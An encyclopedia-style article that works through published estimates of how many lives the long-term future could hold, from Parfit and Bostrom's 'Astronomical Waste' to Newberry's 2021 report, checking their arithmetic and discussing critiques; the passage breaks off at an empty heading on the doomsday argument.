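# Estimates of how many lives the long-term future could hold

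## The question and Bostrom's first figures, 2003

Estimates of the size of the long-term future are calculations of how many people could live if humanity does not die out. Philosophers have made most of them, starting in the early 2000s, based on how many stars settlers from Earth could reach, how much energy those stars give off, and how many people or minds that energy could sustain. The results range from about 10^13 lives, if people stay on Earth, to 10^58, if minds run on computers throughout the reachable universe. Some philosophers use the numbers to argue that preventing human extinction should come before almost anything else people might work on or fund. Others think the numbers are inflated, or that they should not settle the matter even if they are right.

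For comparison, Kaneda and Haub (2021) estimate in the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people have ever been born, of whom the 8 billion now alive make up nearly 7 per cent. The estimate is rough because the count starts in 190,000 BCE and there are no population data for more than 99 per cent of human existence.

Larger numbers are easier to write as powers of ten. 10^11 is a 1 followed by eleven zeros, or a hundred billion, so there have been about 10^11 human births so far. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, an increase of one "order of magnitude". Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing them means subtracting the exponents. Large differences are easy to miss in this notation. For example, 10^38 is a million billion times 10^23.

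The usual unit is a life of about a hundred years, or the same amount of experience in some other kind of being. A *capacity estimate* gives the number of lives that the available resources could support, regardless of how likely anyone is to use them that way. The *expected number of lives* is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose the stars within reach could support 10^20 lives, people have a one-in-ten chance of settling them, and hardly anyone will live otherwise. The capacity is then 10^20 and the expected number is 10^19. Raising the chance of settlement from 10 per cent to 10.1 per cent adds 10^17 expected lives, which is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to fund an action that would do so. Most headline figures in the literature are capacity estimates.

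### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit did much to make the size of the future matter to ethics. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit himself believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

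If only deaths counted, most people would be right to see a bigger difference between peace and the smaller war than between the smaller war and extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and extinction kills only 80 million more. Parfit disagrees because extinction would also prevent everything that could come afterwards. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a day, everything up to now would fill a fraction of a second, and extinction would lose the rest. Psychologists later asked people to make this comparison in experiments. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, attributes the common answer to gut feeling, which keeps people from thinking about the long term at all.

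Parfit expected people with very different values to agree about extinction. Classical utilitarians would say that it destroys a vast sum of possible happiness. People who value what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods" care little for sums of happiness, but they would mourn the lost science, art and moral progress of later centuries. Only the utilitarians need to estimate how many people the future could hold. A future of 10^13 people might contain all the great art and justice anyone could want, and it isn't obvious that a future of 10^38 people would be better in those respects.

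The theory behind counting future lives is the *total view*, which holds that the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing, whenever they live. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), the philosophers Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas define total value in the utilitarian version as average wellbeing multiplied by the number of people. Doubling the number of lives at the same average therefore doubles the value, however large the population already is.

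### The figures in "Astronomical Waste"

Parfit did not estimate how many lives the future could hold. Two attempts to do so appeared in June 2002, in an online symposium that Walker (2002) announced in *Practical Cosmology Symposium* for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. One was by the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the other by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published his in 2003 as "Astronomical Waste".

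Bostrom starts from the fact that stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it. An advanced civilisation could run on that energy, so each century that passes before people settle the stars loses the lives it could have supported. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that contains the Milky Way, and takes it to have 10^13 stars.

Bostrom's main case supposes digital persons, minds that run on computers and matter morally as humans do. It also supposes that a civilisation builds a planet-sized computer around each star, capable of 10^42 operations per second. He estimates that a human brain needs 10^17 operations per second, and that simulating an adequate environment for the mind adds little. One star could then run 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38. For readers who doubt that a computer could hold a person, he repeats the calculation with biological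 humans, assuming 10^10 around an average star, slightly more than the Earth's current population.

| | Digital persons | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Minds or people per star | 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^25 | 10^10 |
| Alive at any one time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10^29 | over 10^13 |

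Each life lasts a century, so the number alive at once equals the number lost per century. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so the digital figure is 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up.

Bostrom explains where the computing figures come from in another 2003 paper, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* The 10^42 operations per second is a rough estimate that Robert Bradbury made in 2000 for a computer with about the mass of a large planet. For the brain, Hans Moravec scaled up from a well-understood piece of nervous tissue in the retina and got 10^14 operations per second, while Bostrom had worked from the number of synapses and their firing rates and got 10^16 to 10^17. Bostrom used the top of his range, which yields the fewest minds. Moravec's figure would have raised the total from 10^38 to 10^41. Bostrom's caution covers only the brain, however. If planet-sized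 computers turn out to be a million times weaker than Bradbury guessed, the total falls by six orders of magnitude, and nobody has built anything that would test his guess. The biological estimate doesn't depend on computing power, but it is uncertain for another reason, since it requires habitats for ten billion people around the average star, including all the dim ones.

All of these figures are rates of loss. The 10^38 figure is the number of potential lives lost through one century's delay, not the total number of people the future could hold. Calculating a total also requires an estimate of how long the stars, or the civilisation, will last. Bostrom did not calculate totals until his later work, in 2013 and 2014, and the 10^38 figure is not directly comparable with them because it is a rate.

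Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, had estimated a far larger rate for the same supercluster, about 5 × 10^46 lives per century. He calculated that a civilisation using all the starlight the supercluster emits in a century could process at most 5 × 10^70 bits, the thermodynamic limit for computers running at the temperature of deep space. He assumed that the civilisation would reach a tenth of that limit, and divided the result by 10^23 bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of one human being.

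Bostrom cites the result as 10^46 and sets it aside. He wanted a lower bound that a sceptic would struggle to reduce, and no known technology comes near putting all that lost energy to use. Ćirković had allowed for 90 per cent waste, but that lowers the answer by only one order of magnitude, and computers at the thermodynamic limit are still a demanding assumption. If one treats a bit and an operation as roughly the same thing, Ćirković's civilisation gets about 10^5 times as much computing from the same stars. His humans also need less of it. He allows 10^23 bits for each, however long the life lasts, while Bostrom allows 3 × 10^26 operations for a century of brain activity. Together these two differences in assumptions about computing, rather than any difference in astronomy, account for the whole gap of more than eight orders of magnitude.

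### Delay against risk

Bostrom rejects the conclusion that these figures favor haste. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add 10^29 lives, or 10^13 on the biological count, which is more than any charity could save. But this reasoning leaves out the chance that settlement never happens.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or any other event that permanently and drastically cuts down what humanity could become. Let *p* be the probability that humanity avoids one and goes on to settle the supercluster, *L* the number of lives per century once it has, and *T* the number of centuries for which the resources last. A delay of *d* centuries leaves an expected number of lives equal to

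*p* × *L* × (*T* − *d*).

Suppose a delay of *d* years would raise *p* by one percentage point. The delay is worthwhile if *d* is less than 0.01 × *T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01). Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, the permissible delay is at least 10 million years even when survival is otherwise nearly certain, and close to 20 million when *p* is a half. Bostrom gives the figure as over 10 million years. People alive today could cause or prevent delays of only years or decades, so on the total view even a tiny effect on the odds of survival outweighs any effect on the date. He concludes that utilitarians should make safety their first, second, third and fourth priority.

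*L* has dropped out of the inequality, so the choice between safety and speed is the same whether the supercluster would hold 10^38 digital persons, 10^23 humans, or only a few thousand people. The argument depends on the length of time. The size of *L* matters when someone compares safety with a good that doesn't grow with the future, such as curing a disease now, because the case for safety then depends entirely on the enormous figures.

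The percentage point is a reduction in *cumulative risk*, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over the whole future. Cutting one century's risk by a point lowers cumulative risk by less than a point if later centuries are dangerous too.

### Whether lives add up

Bostrom states three assumptions about value that his argument requires. The first is that the future lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because most people believe it of present lives. The second is that one person's wellbeing doesn't count for less because many other people are also happy, and the third is that a good doesn't count for less because it comes later. A theory that values friendship, noble character or beauty as well as pleasure is compatible with all three.

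He adds that the conditions can be relaxed a little, and that a theory might discount future goods to some degree and still reach his conclusion. A constant yearly rate leaves very little room for this. At 1 per cent a year, a good 8,800 years away must be 10^38 times as large as a present one to count the same, which cancels out the entire digital figure. The Virgo Supercluster is roughly 100 million light-years across, so filling it would take at least tens of millions of years. Over that time, even a rate of one thousandth of a per cent would make 10^38 lives count for less than one present life. In practice the argument requires either no discounting for time as such or a rate that falls towards zero.

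Bostrom also allows for theories in which value is only partly additive, perhaps because they value diversity and a huge population brings fewer new kinds of life per person. He thinks his argument still holds if some significant component of the good adds up across lives. This reply is sound against a mixed theory, because if half of value is additive, the additive half of 10^38 lives is still equivalent to 5 × 10^37 lives.

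Some theories have no such component. In the 1980s the philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng described views on which each added life counts for less than the one before, and the total can never pass a ceiling. Tarsney and Thomas write the simplest of them as average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards an upper bound. If average wellbeing is 1 and the function is *n* ÷ (*n* + 10^12), where *n* is the number of people who ever live, the 10^11 people so far give a value of 0.09, and a total of 10^13 gives 0.91. Further people add little, and the difference between 10^23 people and 10^38 is about one part in a hundred billion.

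Bostrom's preference for safety over speed survives on such a theory, and even gets stronger. A century's delay loses almost no value when the total will end up at the ceiling anyway, while extinction now would forfeit nine tenths of all the value there could ever be. Survival makes the world eleven times better, which is a great deal, but it no longer outweighs every other concern by twenty or thirty orders of magnitude. A defender of Bostrom can answer that the ceiling might be much higher, since a function of this kind can stay nearly linear up to any population one likes. That is true, but the defender then has to explain why it should bend at 10^50 and not at 10^12.

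Tarsney and Thomas offer a more interesting defence. Most of the beings who ever live will exist whatever we do: past humans, past animals, perhaps people on other planets. If this background population is large, then under a theory that puts a ceiling on the value of population size, that value is already close to the ceiling, and the only way to improve the world is to raise the average. Adding *X* people to a background of *Z* changes the average by an amount proportional to *X* ÷ (*X* + *Z*). When *Z* is much larger than *X*, that is nearly proportional to *X*, so the theory gives nearly the same results as adding up lives, with each counted by how much its wellbeing exceeds the background average.

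They work through an example using the plain average view, on which only average wellbeing matters. It compares a future of 10^17 people (ten billion a century for a billion years) with raising the wellbeing of the present generation's 10^10 people by half. The future people have twice the present generation's initial wellbeing, and the background population has an average wellbeing of zero. With no background population, the future is worth about twice as much as the improvement. With a background of 10^13, their cautious count of past mammals adjusted for lifespan and brain size, it is worth about 4,000 times as much. With 10^20, as there would be if the universe held a thousand other civilisations as large as ours might become, it is worth 40 million times as much, the same as on an additive view. On these assumptions, the simplest ceiling theories rate the future at least as highly.

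This gives Bostrom only part of what he needs. With the mammals alone, the ratio stays near 4,000 however big the future gets, so 10^38 future lives count for no more than 10^17 did. The larger number counts in full only if the rest of the universe holds even more beings, and nobody knows whether it does. If those beings were on average happier than our descendants, humanity's survival would make the world worse on this view. Tarsney and Thomas also leave open how such theories should handle risk, whereas Bostrom's argument is about probabilities throughout. His reply therefore works against theories that are partly additive, but against theories with a real ceiling it depends on facts about distant galaxies.

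### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Other people reject counting possible future lives. They hold what philosophers call person-affecting views, which say that morality concerns those who exist or will exist regardless of what we choose, and that someone who never comes into being has lost nothing. Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for people who hold these views.

If nobody now alive has a real chance of seeing the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people of 2003, or 2.4 billion century-long lives in total. Bostrom considers this a terrible loss, but in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important but would not override every other goal, and what a given person should do would depend on where that person can help most. However, Bostrom thinks the chance is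 too large to ignore, since medicine might be able to halt ageing within a few decades. In that case people alive today have an enormous amount to gain, but only if they escape catastrophe and live until the technology arrives. Speed therefore becomes a serious goal alongside safety, although it hardly matters on the total view.

Bostrom calculates on this person-affecting basis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In his simplest model, immediately launching an AI far more capable than humans raises average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400 if it goes well. Launching therefore increases life expectancy as long as the chance of the AI killing everyone is below about 97 per cent. He leaves the analysis that counts possible future generations for later work, and warns in a note that judging the best timing, all things considered, would require including other important factors.

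## Bostrom's totals for the whole future, 2013 and 2014

Bostrom gave rates of loss in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and later gave totals for the whole future, first in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and then in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than humans. The figure of 10^58 lives comes from the book and appears in neither paper. The corresponding total in the 2013 paper is 10^52.

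### The totals of 2013

Bostrom's smallest total assumes that people never leave the Earth. He follows Parfit in supposing that the planet will stay habitable for another billion years, and assumes that it can sustain a billion people at a time, about an eighth of today's population. That makes 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Only the population figure is cautious, because Bostrom expects the brightening Sun to overheat the Earth in about a billion years anyway.

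For humans who settle other planets, Bostrom gives 10^34 years of life and lists the inputs in a note. The reachable universe has a radius of 4.74 billion parsecs, or 15.5 billion light-years, and so a volume of 1.3 × 10^79 cubic metres. Ordinary matter has an average density of 4.55 × 10^-28 kilograms per cubic metre, so the region contains 6 × 10^51 kilograms of it, the mass of 3 × 10^21 Suns. He also lists a "luminosity ratio" of about 100. His total comes out right if this means that 100 solar masses of matter produce as much starlight as one Sun, which leaves 3 × 10^19 stars. He assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. That gives 3 × 10^16 planets with 10^18 years of life on each, for a total of 3 × 10^34 years, or roughly 10^32 lives.

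Bostrom concedes that the last three inputs (the ratio, the share of stars with a planet, and the population of each planet over time) are debatable. He adds that changing them by a few orders of magnitude hardly affects the conclusion, because the total is so large.

The digital total uses the same stars and the computing figures from 2003. If each star powers 10^42 operations per second for 5 billion years, or 1.6 × 10^17 seconds, then 3 × 10^19 stars power about 5 × 10^78 operations. A brain that needs 10^17 operations per second uses 3 × 10^24 in a year. Dividing the total operations by this yearly figure yields 1.5 × 10^54 years of experience. Bostrom gives 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives.

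Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online reference work, also estimates about 10^54 years of good life. It assumes each star supports 10^25 lives at a time for a billion years, which implies about 10^20 stars. The agreement adds little support because the entry starts from the same 10^42 operations per second.

### Two slips in the paper

The paper equates the 10^54 years with 10^71 operations, although its own inputs give nearly 10^79. At the stated 10^17 operations per second for a brain, 10^71 operations would run one for only 3 × 10^46 years. Multiplying 10^54 by 10^17 gives exactly 10^71, so the mistake was probably a failure to convert years to seconds. The total in years is correct, but anyone who starts from the printed number of operations will get a result more than seven orders of magnitude too low.

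The other slip is in a comparison meant to show how little the odds matter. Bostrom gives the estimate of 10^52 lives a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves an expected 10^50 lives. He then imagines cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20. The product is 10^30 lives, but Bostrom puts it at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10^20.

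The error makes the total too low, which weakens Bostrom's own case. Correcting it would matter little to the argument, since a reader unmoved by 10^20 lives is unlikely to be persuaded by 10^30. But the journal printed a result that was wrong by a factor of ten billion, which suggests that numbers of this size are very hard to check by intuition.

### How *Superintelligence* reaches 10^58

In the book, Bostrom estimates that self-copying probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars before cosmic expansion carries the rest out of range. At 99 per cent of light speed, they could reach 2 × 10^20. He assumes that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on or make habitable, again with a billion inhabitants for a billion years. At the higher speed, that gives 2 × 10^19 planets with 10^16 lives on each, or about 10^35 lives in total.

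The 2013 inputs give 10^32 lives for the same kind of future, compared with 10^35 in 2014. The higher assumed share of habitable planets accounts for a hundredfold increase, and the larger number of stars accounts for most of the rest. Bostrom thinks 10^35 is probably far too low even for biological humans. Building new planets out of spare matter would add a couple of orders of magnitude. Living inside huge rotating cylinders, designed by the physicist Gerard O'Neill, could bring the total to 10^43.

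To estimate the number of digital persons, Bostrom imagines surrounding each star with solar collectors and running computers on the captured energy. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature and is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. At that limit, the Sun's output of 4 × 10^26 watts could power roughly 10^47 operations per second if each operation erases one bit. With 2 × 10^20 stars that each shine for 10^18 seconds, about 30 billion years, the total is 2 × 10^85 operations.

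Bostrom rounds this to "at least" 10^85. He estimates that running one human mind takes 10^18 operations per second, so a century takes 3 × 10^27, which he rounds to 10^27. The result is 10^58 lives. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, gives the same 10^85 operations and 10^58 lives.

| Input | 2013 | 2014 | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 3 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 | × 7 |
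| Operations per second per star | 10^42 | 10^47 | × 100,000 |
| Seconds that a star shines | 1.6 × 10^17 | 10^18 | × 6 |
| Operations per life | 3 × 10^26 | 10^27 | ÷ 3 |
| Lives | 10^52 | 10^58 | about × 1,000,000 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from assuming more efficient computers. In 2014 Bostrom assumed computing near the thermodynamic limit at room temperature, where the limit allows about a hundredth as much computing as in the cold of deep space. He had avoided a similar assumption in 2003, when he set Ćirković's figure aside. He still calls the 2014 result a lower bound, and it is one in the sense that computers that erase fewer bits or run colder could do more with the same energy. But the assumption is generous as a forecast of what engineers will build. Using the 2003 assumption about computers and keeping the rest of the 2014 calculation gives 10^53.

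Far more lives may be physically possible. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom cites a calculation that a civilisation could perform 10^121 operations if it saved all the mass and energy within reach until the universe stopped cooling. At 10^27 operations per life, that would be 10^94 lives. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the civilisation would have to wait more than a trillion years and then compute extremely slowly, because every erased bit warms the machine and the heat takes a long time to escape. Ord treats such figures only as an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such low temperatures.

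### How much of the universe is within reach

The astronomical assumptions behind these totals are firmer than the engineering ones. Ord calculates that light leaving the Earth today could reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Anything farther is receding too fast for anyone to reach. Bostrom's radius of 15.5 billion light-years gives a volume about 17% smaller.

Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies in this region, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, at least five times Bostrom's highest count. The digital total shouldn't rise in proportion, because energy limits the computing and most stars are much dimmer than the Sun. Ord estimates the region's total starlight at 4 × 10^46 watts, equal to 10^20 Suns. Bostrom treats each of his 2 × 10^20 stars as a Sun, so his total power is close to Ord's.

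Speed makes more difference. If a ship keeps regaining the speed it loses to cosmic expansion, the distance it can cover is proportional to its speed, so the matter within its range grows with the cube of its speed. Ships limited to a tenth of light speed could reach a thousandth as much matter as light can, which would reduce 10^58 to about 10^55. Bostrom's counts fall more steeply, by a factor of 33 between 99 and 50 per cent of light speed, compared with 8 under the cube rule. Coasting would explain the difference, because expansion can cut the range of ships that don't regain their speed by up to half.

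Settlers travelling at less than about 0.2 per cent of light speed might never leave the Milky Way. The Milky Way shines as brightly as 10^11 Suns, so on the 2014 assumptions it could still support 10^49 digital lives. This is nine orders of magnitude fewer than the total with other galaxies included, but someone who adds up lives would have much the same case for caring about the future.

Neither of Bostrom's calculations accounts for travel time. According to Ord, even at the speed of light it would take 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies, and 60 billion to get to 90 per cent. In Bostrom's 2013 calculation, stars last an average of 5 billion years and no new ones form. Most of them would go dark before anyone arrived, so the 2013 digital total includes much starlight that nobody could collect. The 2014 total has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its stars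 last about 30 billion years.

This need not lower the totals much. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and new ones will keep forming. Ord also notes that stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could use that energy would lose little from the wasted starlight. But the total would then depend on power stations built around black holes, which is more speculative than collecting sunlight.

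Ord's figures also bear on the choice between speed and safety. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume, so it takes 50 million years to lose 1 per cent. On this measure, a delay that raises the chance of success by 1 per cent is worthwhile if it lasts less than about 50 million years, compared with the 10 million Bostrom allowed in 2003.

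All of this assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord warns that the model isn't settled. If the acceleration stops, his limits may not apply and cosmologists would have to work out new ones.

### Other civilisations

Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives also assumes that the observable universe contains no other civilisations, a condition he states in *Superintelligence*. Ord shows that the relevant region differs somewhat from the observable universe. A civilisation that exists today could compete with humanity for some galaxies if it is less than 33 billion light-years away, which is well within the observable universe. One that started much earlier could have come from beyond the observable universe.

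The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues argue that there probably are competitors. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), they distinguish quiet civilisations, which are hard to detect, from "loud" ones, which expand and visibly change the regions they occupy. Their evidence is how early humanity appeared. If advanced life has to pass through several very unlikely evolutionary steps, most of it should appear late, on planets that stay habitable far longer than the Earth. Humanity then looks implausibly early, unless there were fewer than two such steps and habitable planets are also short-lived. Loud civilisations would explain this earliness, because they fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers, so any species that sees an empty sky must have evolved before that happened.

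If the model is right, humanity can expand only until it reaches the territory of neighbouring civilisations. If they leave us a thousandth of the reachable galaxies, or about 20 million, the capacity falls from 10^58 lives to 10^55. That is a smaller change than the one Bostrom made by assuming a different kind of computer.

On the total view, it matters more that other civilisations would use many of the galaxies humanity failed to settle, because their lives count too. The loss from human extinction would then be the difference between the value we would have created in those galaxies and the value they would create. Nobody knows how large that difference is, or even whether we would have created more. Other civilisations also make delay more harmful, because they keep expanding while we wait.

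The evidence so far doesn't settle whether alien civilisations exist. Astronomers in the G-HAT survey used data from an infrared space telescope to look for galaxies where a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts this as evidence that civilisations running whole galaxies are rare or absent, but argues that machines could spread without using enough energy to be noticed. Civilisations that spread this way might leave most of the starlight for others, if they allowed others into their territory.

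Ord gives another reason to doubt that an empty sky means no civilisations are expanding towards us. A civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would become visible from Earth only once it had covered half the distance here, and one expanding at nearly light speed would arrive almost as soon as we saw it. The survey therefore provides little evidence about fast civilisations that set out recently, which are among those that would take galaxies from us.

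### From 10^16 lives to maxipok

In 2013, Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk should take priority, starting from his smallest total, 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would save an expected 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. The total doesn't depend on people settling space or living in computers, so readers who doubt that either will happen can still accept the argument.

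The 10^-8 reduction, like the one-percentage-point reduction in Bostrom's 2003 paper, must apply to cumulative risk, not just to risk in the present century. The philosopher David Thorstad has since objected that even this seemingly tiny cut in cumulative risk requires a very safe world.

Bostrom says that one might value the slightest reduction in existential risk above saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that saving a billion people would itself change existential risk, for better or worse, and that this side effect almost certainly matters more than the direct benefit. His rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is to "maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

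The rule covers more than extinction. Bostrom also counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have, develops it but makes irreparably poor use of it, or starts well and then permanently ruins its prospects. A billion years on Earth with roughly today's technology would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even though it would contain the 10^16 lives that Bostrom uses to show how bad such a catastrophe would be. That total, his smallest, is a reason to prevent extinction, but preventing permanent stagnation has to be justified by the larger totals or by something other than the number of lives.

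Bostrom says that maxipok has exceptions, since there are clearly other moral ends than preventing existential catastrophe. It is meant for people acting "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and he recommends it partly because such altruism is too scarce to spread over less effective projects. It also differs from choosing the action with the best worst case. Extinction is possible whatever we do, so following that rule would mean assuming extinction is coming and partying. In a note, he grants that theories which add up value have unsolved problems with infinite amounts and with extremely small chances. The problem with small chances is awkward for him because his digital example relies on a chance of 10^-20.

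The philosopher Émile Torres objects that this way of counting makes present suffering look negligible. Torres quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom calls the world wars and the great epidemics "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Torres also imagines someone who can press either a button that saves a billion living people from electrocution or one that lowers existential risk by an almost undetectable amount. Torres says that, on Bostrom's view, the second button is obviously the right choice.

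Torres is right about the arithmetic. With 10^16 lives at stake, any cut in risk larger than 10^-7 outweighs a billion lives. With a 1 per cent chance of 10^52 lives, a cut of just over 10^-41 is enough, which is too small for anyone ever to measure. The "mere ripples" passage is less callous in context, since Bostrom calls the disasters tragic for the people they struck and is talking about their effect on total happiness and on humanity's long-term fate. The limits he puts on maxipok also allow him to press the first button.

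But Bostrom doesn't say how much weight the other moral ends have, or when they should take priority. If they are simply added to the sum, a future of 10^52 lives will far outweigh them. To favor saving the billion people, he would have to treat some duties to the living as limits on what the sum can justify, or give tiny probabilities less than full weight, and the 2013 paper does neither.

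## Newberry's estimate of expected lives and its use in the case for longtermism, 2021

Bostrom's totals, up to 10^58 lives, are capacity estimates. Apart from an illustrative probability of 1 per cent in 2013, he didn't say how likely anyone is to reach them. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) tried to estimate an expected number of lives, which he thought nobody had seriously attempted before. He concludes that the future holds at least 10^14 lives in expectation if people stay on Earth, and about 10^30 once other futures are included. He calls the report a working draft that probably contains errors, and some of its errors are large.

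### Duration times carrying capacity

Newberry considers futures limited to the Earth, the Solar System, the Milky Way and the reachable universe. For each, he multiplies the number of centuries humanity would last by the carrying capacity. Readers then enter their own probabilities into a simple model, which averages the results.

For the Earth, Newberry starts from how long *Homo sapiens* has already survived, which is at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1-in-87,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. Considering only natural causes, 87,000 more years is therefore a cautious estimate. Other comparisons give longer spans: about a million years for related human species, 1 to 10 million for mammal species, and 30 to 100 million between mass extinctions.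 He settles on a million years and a population of 11 billion, the United Nations projection for 2100, which gives 1.1 × 10^14 lives.

He argues that human-made dangers barely change this. Most of the estimates he cites put the risk of extinction within a century between 1 and 20 per cent. At worst, such risks can cut a million years to zero, whereas a civilisation that made itself safe might last a billion. The argument works only if the danger passes, because a 20 per cent risk every century would leave an expected future of about 500 years. Later critics recalculated his table with continuing risk.

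Energy limits how many people the Solar System can hold. The Sun gives off about two billion times the light that reaches the Earth, so Newberry multiplies 11 billion people by two billion and gets 2 × 10^19 people. He treats every duration between one million and five billion years as equally likely, which gives an average of 2.5 billion years. That is generous, because it implies a 90 per cent chance that a civilisation settled across the Solar System lasts more than 500 million years.

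For the Milky Way, Newberry's upper limit on duration is ten trillion years, when stars stop forming. The average is then five trillion, which he halves to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. He uses the same duration for the reachable universe and multiplies the carrying capacity by the number of galaxies.

For his digital estimates, Newberry assumes that a digital person needs about 20 watts, the same as a human brain, and that 1 per cent of the available light powers digital persons. One per cent of the Sun's output is 4 × 10^24 watts, enough for about 10^23 of them. Bostrom assumed in 2014 that each would need only about 0.003 watts and that all the starlight would be used. Those two differences lower Newberry's total by nearly six orders of magnitude, but he also assumes more stars and a much longer future,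 so his total is only four orders of magnitude below Bostrom's.

| Limit of settlement | Centuries | Biological lives per century | Biological total | Digital lives per century | Digital total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, from the age of our species | 10^3 | 10^10 | 10^13 | – | – |
| Earth, from related species or mammals | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Earth, from mass extinctions | 10^6 | 10^10 | 10^16 | – | – |
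| Solar System | 10^8 (digital 10^7) | 10^19 | 10^27 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 | 10^34 | 10^45 |
| Reachable universe | 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^45 | 10^44 | 10^54 |

Newberry's evidence that digital persons will exist is thin. He cites surveys from 2014 and 2016 in which most AI researchers expected machines to match humans at work this century, but he concedes that such a machine need not be a person. His argument only requires that the probability of digital persons not be near zero, and the surveys are enough to show that.

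### Mistakes in the report

The most consequential mistake is in the Milky Way's biological carrying capacity. Newberry says he multiplies the Solar System's figure by the number of stars, which gives 10^19 × 10^11 = 10^30 lives per century, but he writes 10^25. The error carries over to his figure for the reachable universe. It also shows in the ratio of digital persons to biological humans, which is about 10^4 on Earth and in the Solar System but 10^9 in the two larger regions, though his method gives no reason for the ratio to change. The corrected biological totals are about 10^41 for the Milky Way and 10^50 for the reachable universe.

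The corrected totals are too high for a different reason. To keep up its present output for 2.5 trillion years, the Sun would have to turn about a sixth of its mass into energy, more than a hundred times the share that stars turn into light. A civilisation living on starlight alone could therefore support at most a hundredth of the lives in the corrected biological totals.

Newberry also estimates the expected number of lives for "an extremely conservative reader". This reader assigns a 1-in-10,000 chance to settling the Solar System, rules out settlement beyond it, and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital persons, who get 10^9 times as many lives out of the same resources. Newberry reports 10^28 expected lives. That cannot be right, because even certain settlement of the Solar System gives only 10^27 biological lives. The inputs give 10^-4 × 10^27 = 10^23 biological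 lives, and digital persons add only 10^20. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, quotes the reader's figure as 10^23, which is correct.

The headline estimate of 10^30 is harder to correct. If the reachable universe could hold 10^54 digital lives, an expected total of 10^30 implies that this future has a probability of at most 10^-24. Even a future with biological humans throughout the Milky Way, for which the uncorrected figure is 10^36 lives, could have a probability of no more than one in a million. Yet Newberry argues in the same report that it would be overconfident to dismiss settlement of the galaxy, and "unduly sceptical" to think travel between galaxies close to impossible. Following that advice and assigning the largest future a probability of one in a million would produce an expected total of 10^48.

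The remaining slips matter less. Newberry gives the average of 80 galaxies and 20 billion galaxies as 4 billion and later as 8 billion, but it is 10 billion. He gives one duration as 2.5 trillion years and, a page later, as 50 trillion. One footnote divides by 12 watts instead of 20.

Despite all this, the Earth-bound figure of 10^14 still holds, provided that humanity can expect to last a million years. The broader claim that the expected future is enormous also holds, since 10^23 lives is still about a trillion times the number of people born so far. But the 10^30 figure does not hold, and neither does any other single best estimate.

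### The doomsday argument

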